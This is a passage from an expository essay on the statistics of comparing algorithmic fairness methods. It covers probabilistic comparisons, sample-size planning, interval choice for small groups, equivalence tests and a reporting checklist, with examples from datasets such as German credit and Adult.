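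The usual accuracy loss of 0.02 to 0.04 is less certain on German credit. Jones and colleagues compared the best repetition of an ordinary model with the best repetition of a model that passed, so some of the inflation cancels out, but the remaining inflation could be as large as the loss. The tables also list only the winners, so a reader can't tell whether the next-best method was 0.001 or 0.02 behind.

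### Probabilities instead of averages

In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) propose reporting the probability that one method beats another on accuracy and fairness together. They add one to each of the four counts in each group's confusion matrix, which represents a flat prior. For the women in the original loan example, the counts of 35, 15, 5 and 45 become 36, 16, 6 and 46. The new counts define a probability distribution over the underlying rates.

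A computer draws a set of rates from this distribution, simulates a new confusion matrix of the original size, and calculates its accuracy and fairness gap. Repeating this many times for both methods shows how often each does better. Barrainkua and colleagues ignore differences of up to 0.01. They call one method practically better if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining draws are ties or trade-offs, in which one method is more accurate and the other fairer.

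Comparing two methods by their confusion matrices assesses accuracy and fairness together, but it doesn't use the fact that both methods were tested on the same people. A confusion matrix contains only totals, so we can't tell from it on which people the methods disagree. As a result, the estimated uncertainty about the difference between the methods will often be too large.

Cross-validation needs an adjustment because the training sets overlap. Barrainkua and colleagues add up the matrices from the K folds and divide every count by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from different folds. With ten folds and the common approximation ρ = 1/10, the 1,000 borrowers in German credit count as 526. Barrainkua and colleagues also estimate a separate ρ for each method and group, by comparing how much its results vary with how much those of a support vector machine (SVM) vary.

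To check the probabilities, they ran ten-fold cross-validation on German credit 10,000 times, measuring the TPR gap between younger and older borrowers. In one comparison, a linear SVM with a fairness constraint (Donini et al., 2018) was practically better than a linear SVM with post-processing in 83% of the runs and practically worse in 2%.

They then picked an unusual run in which the averages favoured the post-processed SVM. Under their model with ρ = 1/10, the post-processed SVM had a 36% chance of being better and the constrained SVM had a 32% chance. With their preferred estimate of ρ, the chances were 17% and 51%. This estimate correctly ranked the constrained SVM first, but with much less confidence than the 10,000 runs justified.

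Barrainkua and colleagues also reconsidered comparisons from the 2018 paper. The table gives each method's accuracy and TPR gap.

| Dataset | Method A | Method B | Conclusion from the figures alone | Probability from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | SVM (0.84, 0.07) | Constrained SVM (0.83, 0.09) | A is better | 54% that A is better |
| Adult | Linear SVM (0.805, 0.05) | Constrained linear SVM (0.801, 0.01) | Trade-off | 77% that B is better |
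| Adult | Linear SVM (0.805, 0.05) | Post-processed SVM (0.805, 0.14) | A is better | 93% that A is better |
| German credit | Post-processed SVM (0.71, 0.11) | Post-processed linear SVM (0.61, 0.15) | A is better | 78% that A is better |
| German credit | Constrained linear SVM (0.69, 0.05) | Post-processed linear SVM (0.61, 0.15) | A is better | 91% that A is better |

In the first row, an apparently clear win is now little better than a coin flip. The second row changes mainly because of the 0.01 margin, since anyone who ignored an accuracy difference of 0.004 would also prefer the constrained SVM. In the fourth row, the model is still overconfident, since Method A was practically better in only 46% of the 10,000 runs. The published result came from an unusually favourable split of the data.

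*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites this work as evidence that ordinary sampling fluctuation can reverse conclusions about fairness. But the 10,000 runs show only how results vary when the same 1,000 borrowers are divided in different ways. A method that wins 83% of the runs does not necessarily have an 83% chance of being better for the bank's next customers.

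## What should a comparison report, and how large must its test set be?

Researchers should base the size of a test set on the smallest fairness gap they want to detect. They need to choose that gap before testing, because afterwards they could dismiss any gap they failed to detect as too small to matter.

### Planning the size

The *Statistical primer* (2018), a guide to sample-size calculations, gives a formula for comparing two proportions. If the groups' TPRs are p₁ and p₂ and their average is p̄, each group needs about

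n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

people with a favourable true label. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For TPRs of 0.875 and 0.825, the answer is about 800 people in each group, four times the number of "female" borrowers with good credit in the whole German credit file.

The two TPRs in the next table are centred on 0.85. The last two columns give the total size of a random test set with the same mix of men, women and labels as German credit or Adult. These sizes account for the larger number of men, which reduces the number of women with favourable labels needed for the test by about 30% for German credit's mix and 40% for Adult's.

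| True TPR gap | Favourable labels needed in each group | Test set like German credit | Test set like Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 81,000 |
| 0.05 | 800 | 2,800 | 13,000 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 700 | 3,200 |

A 30% test split of Adult is just large enough to detect a gap of 0.05, but even all 48,842 rows would be too few to detect a gap of 0.02. On German credit, detecting a gap of 0.10 would require a test set of 700 of the 1,000 rows, leaving 300 for training. Estimates of rates near 0.5 vary more, so detecting a gap of 0.05 between such rates requires nearly 1,600 people in each group.

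When researchers compare two methods on the same people, the required test set size depends mainly on how often the methods disagree. To detect a reduction of 0.05 in the TPR gap, each group needs about 620 people with a favourable label if the methods disagree on 10% of them, and about 1,900 if they disagree on 30%. Testing many hypotheses also requires a larger test set. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons raises the 800 in the table to almost 2,000.

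Medical studies that test a risk model on new patients have the same problem. Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, say that many are too small to give reliable answers, and they recommend calculating the sample size for the particular model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb. A sample large enough for the population as a whole may still include very few people from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (2025) describes a model for acute kidney injury for which a standard calculation gives a minimum of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, only some of whom would have the condition.

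### Choosing an interval

An interval shows which verdicts a small change could reverse. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) changed only how the computer ran trained models, for example by rounding numbers more coarsely. Among 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, 17 had an interval that contained the pass mark. The changes reversed six of those 17 and none of the other 43.

The standard-error formula gives a good interval when each group has dozens of people with each decision. In larger groups the bootstrap gives almost the same answer for a simple gap, so it is mainly useful for paired differences and measures without a simple formula. The bootstrap fails in tiny cells because it can only redraw people who are already in the test set. If a group has two members and the classifier refuses both, the group's selection rate is zero in every resample.

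A Bayesian interval avoids this by starting from a prior, which spreads probability over the possible rates before the data come in. Ferrara and colleagues use a flat prior that in effect adds one approved and one refused person to each group. The table shows their 95% intervals for selection-rate gaps in Adult.

| Group | People in test split | Large-sample formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
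|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The methods differ noticeably only for the group of 12. A flat prior pulls every rate towards 50%, which is a drawback in groups that small. In the two-person group described earlier, the classifier predicted a low income for both people. Adding the two imaginary people raises the group's selection rate to one in four, compared with about 20% for everyone else. The interval is sensibly wide, but its centre suggests that the group did better than average.

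Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training labels. For the two-person group, these lowered the upper end of the interval from 0.488 to between 0 and 0.04. However, these priors assume that the classifier's decisions resemble the training labels, which a fairness test shouldn't take for granted.

A permutation test gives a p-value instead of an interval. It shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a gap at least as large as the measured one. Debelak (2026) explains in *FairTree* that the test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but the test cases must be independent and the group labels must be interchangeable if there is no real difference. For gaps in TPR or FPR, researchers should shuffle group labels only among people with the same true label, as Roy and colleagues do. Otherwise, differences in base rates could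 distort the result.

In a very small cell, a researcher can count every arrangement instead of shuffling. Suppose a test split of Ricci has 19 candidates who actually passed, 14 of them white, and a classifier correctly predicts a pass for all 14 white candidates but only three of the other five. The TPR gap is 0.40. The two errors could fall on 171 pairs of candidates, and in 10 of those pairs both candidates are among the five. The p-value is 10/171, or 0.058, so even a gap of 40 percentage points is not significant at the 5% level.

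### A test that adapts to group size

Ferrara and colleagues combine the large-sample and Bayesian intervals in one procedure. To compare a group's selection rate with everyone else's, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Count the people in four cells: group members approved, group members refused, others approved and others refused.
2. If all four cells have at least 30 people, calculate a 95% interval for the gap from the standard-error formula.
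3. If any cell has fewer than 30, add one to each of the four counts. The new counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a probability to every possible set of four population shares. Draw many sets of shares from it, calculate the gap for each set, and take the middle 95% of the gaps.
4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

Suppose a bank approves one of ten people in a group and 155 of 290 others, a gap of −0.43 in approval rates. Two cells have fewer than 30 people, so the researcher uses the Bayesian method. The interval runs from about −0.53 to −0.12, which counts as a violation. The large-sample formula would have given −0.63 to −0.24, making the disparity look more certain than it is.

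The minimum of 30 applies to each cell, not to the whole group. A 30% test split of German credit has 93 women, but at a 75% approval rate only about 23 of them are refused, so the test uses the Bayesian method there too.

The exact minimum seems to matter little. On Adult, the procedure found 1,159 violations across all groups and splits with a minimum of 1, 1,118 with a minimum of 5, and 1,097 with a minimum of 30. The total hardly changed above 10. The results on Adult are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong.

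Some groups are too small for the test to find any disadvantage. When the classifier refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals for a significant result, and when it refuses 40%, the group needs eight. At 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all refused. The minimum is about 17 members at 80% and 72 at 95%. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range below these limits the "no-power zone". If a bank refuses 90% of applicants, a few approvals can be enough to show that a tiny group is favoured, but even refusing every member can't show that it is disadvantaged.

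From the 20-split comparison with a fixed limit of 0.1 described earlier, Ferrara and colleagues picked out eight groups as illustrations:

| Dataset and group | Fixed limit of 0.1 | Size-adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, clear gap | Violation | Violation |
| COMPAS, smaller group | Violation | No violation |
| COMPAS, small group | Violation in about half the splits | No violation in any split |
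| COMPAS, larger group | Depends on the split | Violation in every split |
| Adult, clear gap | Violation | Violation |
| Adult, gap too uncertain | Violation | No violation |
| Adult, large group | No violation | Violation |
| Adult, borderline gap | Depends on the split | Depends on the split |

The test gave more consistent results than the fixed limit, but consistency was easier to achieve in the small groups because the test rarely detects a gap there. The fixed limit's result for the large group in Adult was also not clearly wrong. The gap in that group is almost certainly real, but it is below 0.1, and someone who chose that limit may have meant to tolerate gaps of that size.

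### Power with a small minority

Debelak's FairTree searches for groups between which a model's errors differ, and the user doesn't have to specify the groups. In one simulation, a model predicted the scores of 500 essays, and its average error differed by 0.25 points between a minority and everyone else. The table shows how often two versions of FairTree detected the difference.

| Minority among 500 essays | Fluctuation test | Permutation test |
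|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32% | 19% |
| 100 | 91% | 28% |
| 150 | 99% | 37% |
| 250 | Over 99% | 34% |

The fluctuation test sorts the essays by group, adds up the errors one by one and checks whether the running total drifts further than expected by chance. With 50 essays in the minority group, it detected the difference about one time in three. A direct comparison of the two groups' average errors, planned in advance, would have detected it about 80% of the time. The fluctuation test loses some of that power because it doesn't specify in advance where the difference lies.

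FairTree's permutation test did poorly because it compares squared errors, while the fluctuation test keeps each error's sign. Shifting the errors by 0.25 points changes their average by 0.25 but raises the average squared error only slightly. The poor results therefore don't mean that permutation tests are weak in general. In another simulation, where the shift was 0.5 points and the minority was again 10% of 500, both tests detected a difference in at least 90% of datasets.

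Debelak also tested SliceLine, an existing search tool. It never found anything with its default setting, but with a more sensitive setting it flagged a group in 94% of the 100-essay datasets that had no real difference. Whether a search tool flags a group therefore means little until someone has measured the tool's error rates at the relevant sample size.

### Why finding no gap is not evidence of fairness

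Almost any classifier will pass a significance test for a fairness gap if the test set is small enough. On a 30% split of German credit, for instance, the test misses a true TPR gap of 0.05 about six times in seven. The same test detects gaps too small to matter when the test set is very large.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends an equivalence test, long used in drug regulation to show that two products have nearly the same effect. The test assumes that the gap is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. The researcher sets a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable gap, and then calculates a 90% interval. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

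The classifier passes if the whole interval lies between −δ and +δ, and it fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise, there is too little information to decide. The table applies this rule to TPR gaps with a tolerance of 0.05, using the cell sizes and TPR of 0.85 from the earlier calculations.

| Test set | Measured gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalence verdict |
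|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 30% split | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 | No | Insufficient information |
| German credit, 30% split | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 | No | Insufficient information |
| Adult, 30% split | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.048 | No | Pass |
| Adult, 30% split | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | Yes | Fail |
| 10,000 people in each cell | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 | Yes | Pass |

A significance test has the same result for the first three rows, but only the Adult result is evidence that the gap is small. On the German credit split, no classifier with a TPR near 0.85 could pass, because the interval extends 0.09 on either side of the measured gap. In the last row, the gap is clearly real but within the tolerance.

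An equivalence test also needs a large test set. If the true gap is zero, each group needs about 870 people with a favourable label for the classifier to have an 80% chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.05. If the true gap is 0.02, which is still acceptable, each group needs about 1,750. Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula would give about 630 instead of 870, because it allows for error in only one direction. With 630 such people in each group, a classifier with no true gap would pass only about 60% of the time.

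The tolerance can't be derived from statistics alone and requires a judgement. Huang and Hooker take theirs from existing rules, such as the four-fifths rule and the 5% limit on price differences in a draft Colorado insurance regulation. A benchmark has no regulator to set its tolerance, so its organisers have to choose one and justify it before they see any results.

### Does this leave small groups unprotected?

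If researchers report unfairness only when they have strong evidence, a classifier can treat a small group badly without anyone reporting it. The number of such groups grows quickly when several attributes are combined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, for a total of 2,592 groups. Having 800 people with a favourable label in each group would require more than two million people.

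One proposal for handling small groups is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy gaps in small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people whom fairness rules are meant to protect. With a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap, a group that makes up 5% of the population may have a gap of 0.20, and a group below 1% can never exceed the limit. Their principle of minimal justice requires that the standard be no lower for disadvantaged groups than for anyone else.

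They suggest setting a minimum level of performance for every group and describe two ways to apply it. An optimist accepts the classifier unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while a pessimist rejects it unless the data show that every group is above the minimum. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 0.75 and a classifier is right for 20 of the 25 people in one group. The interval for its accuracy runs from 0.67 to 0.93, so the optimist accepts the classifier and the pessimist rejects it. If it were right for 320 of 400 people, the interval would run from 0.77 to 0.83, and both would accept it.

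The pessimist's rule answers the objection well, because a lack of data no longer counts in the classifier's favour. But the simple formula that Himmelreich and colleagues use to illustrate it fails for the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the classifier gets that person right, the estimated uncertainty is zero and the classifier meets any minimum for that group. A Bayesian interval would avoid this. A minimum standard also permits large gaps between groups, since a classifier that is right for 95% of men and 80% of women would meet it.

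The optimist's rule gives developers a reason not to collect data, because a wider interval makes the rule easier to pass. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on growing shares of public datasets, and found that the optimist's score generally rose with more data. However, the extra data also went into training. A company that collected more test data but no more training data would narrow the interval without improving the model, so it could still score better by not collecting the test data.

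Pooling information across groups reduces the noise. One way to pool is to add imaginary cases to small groups, as Briscoe and colleagues do, but this can hide serious unfairness in a very small group. If a group of ten people has a TPR of 0.60 and everyone else has 0.85, adding 30 imaginary cases shrinks the gap from 0.25 to 0.06. Pooling is safer when the question is whether small groups as a whole do worse. Twenty groups of 25 people can together provide fairly strong evidence of this, even if no single group does.

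Collecting more data is the most direct solution, and sampling small groups separately reduces how much is needed. If a group makes up 2% of loan applicants and half of its members would repay, a random sample needs 80,000 applicants to include 800 of the group's repayers. A researcher who samples the group separately needs only 1,600 of its members. This doesn't bias the group's TPR or FPR, although overall accuracy then needs reweighting. However, Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that collecting sensitive data reduces privacy, and a bank can observe repayment only for applicants it approves.

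The strength of evidence required can also depend on how the auditor will use the result. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. For certification, they keep the chance of a false accusation at about 5% even when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance. For screening, they accept more false alarms near the tolerance to miss fewer real violations. A group with too few people for certification could still trigger a screening alarm, and the auditor could then collect more data on that group.

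These replies answer the objection as long as "insufficient information" never counts as a pass. They leave open what a bank should do about a group while the data are too sparse, and the bank may have to decide whether to use the classifier on those people at all.

### A checklist

A sound comparison of fairness methods meets these requirements:

- The researchers choose datasets for their size and variety, with labels that suit the question. FairGround's ready-made collections are one starting point. German credit and Ricci are too small to rank methods.
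- Before testing, they fix the measures, groups, tolerance and smallest acceptable cell. Roy and colleagues had set no minimum cell size for combined attributes, so they could not test the three largest gaps in their audit. Zhang and Chu label every analysis as planned from the start, planned later or exploratory, which lets readers see what the results may have influenced.
- They tune every method on separate validation data and allow each the same number of attempts. An ordinary classifier with group-specific thresholds is among the methods.
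- They report the number of people behind each rate and the minimum detectable gap. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, the size of a gap was a mediocre guide to how often it was significant, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable size raised the correlation to 0.78.
- They give every gap with its sign and an interval suited to the size of the cells.
- For each pair of methods, they report the difference in gaps on the same people, its interval and the number of decisions that changed.
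- They publish the results of every split, seed and setting, and say which of these varied between runs. They also report every measure they calculated, since, as Ferrara and colleagues warn, an auditor who can pick among measures can hide real bias.
- They list results as pass, fail or insufficient information, and never count the last as a pass.
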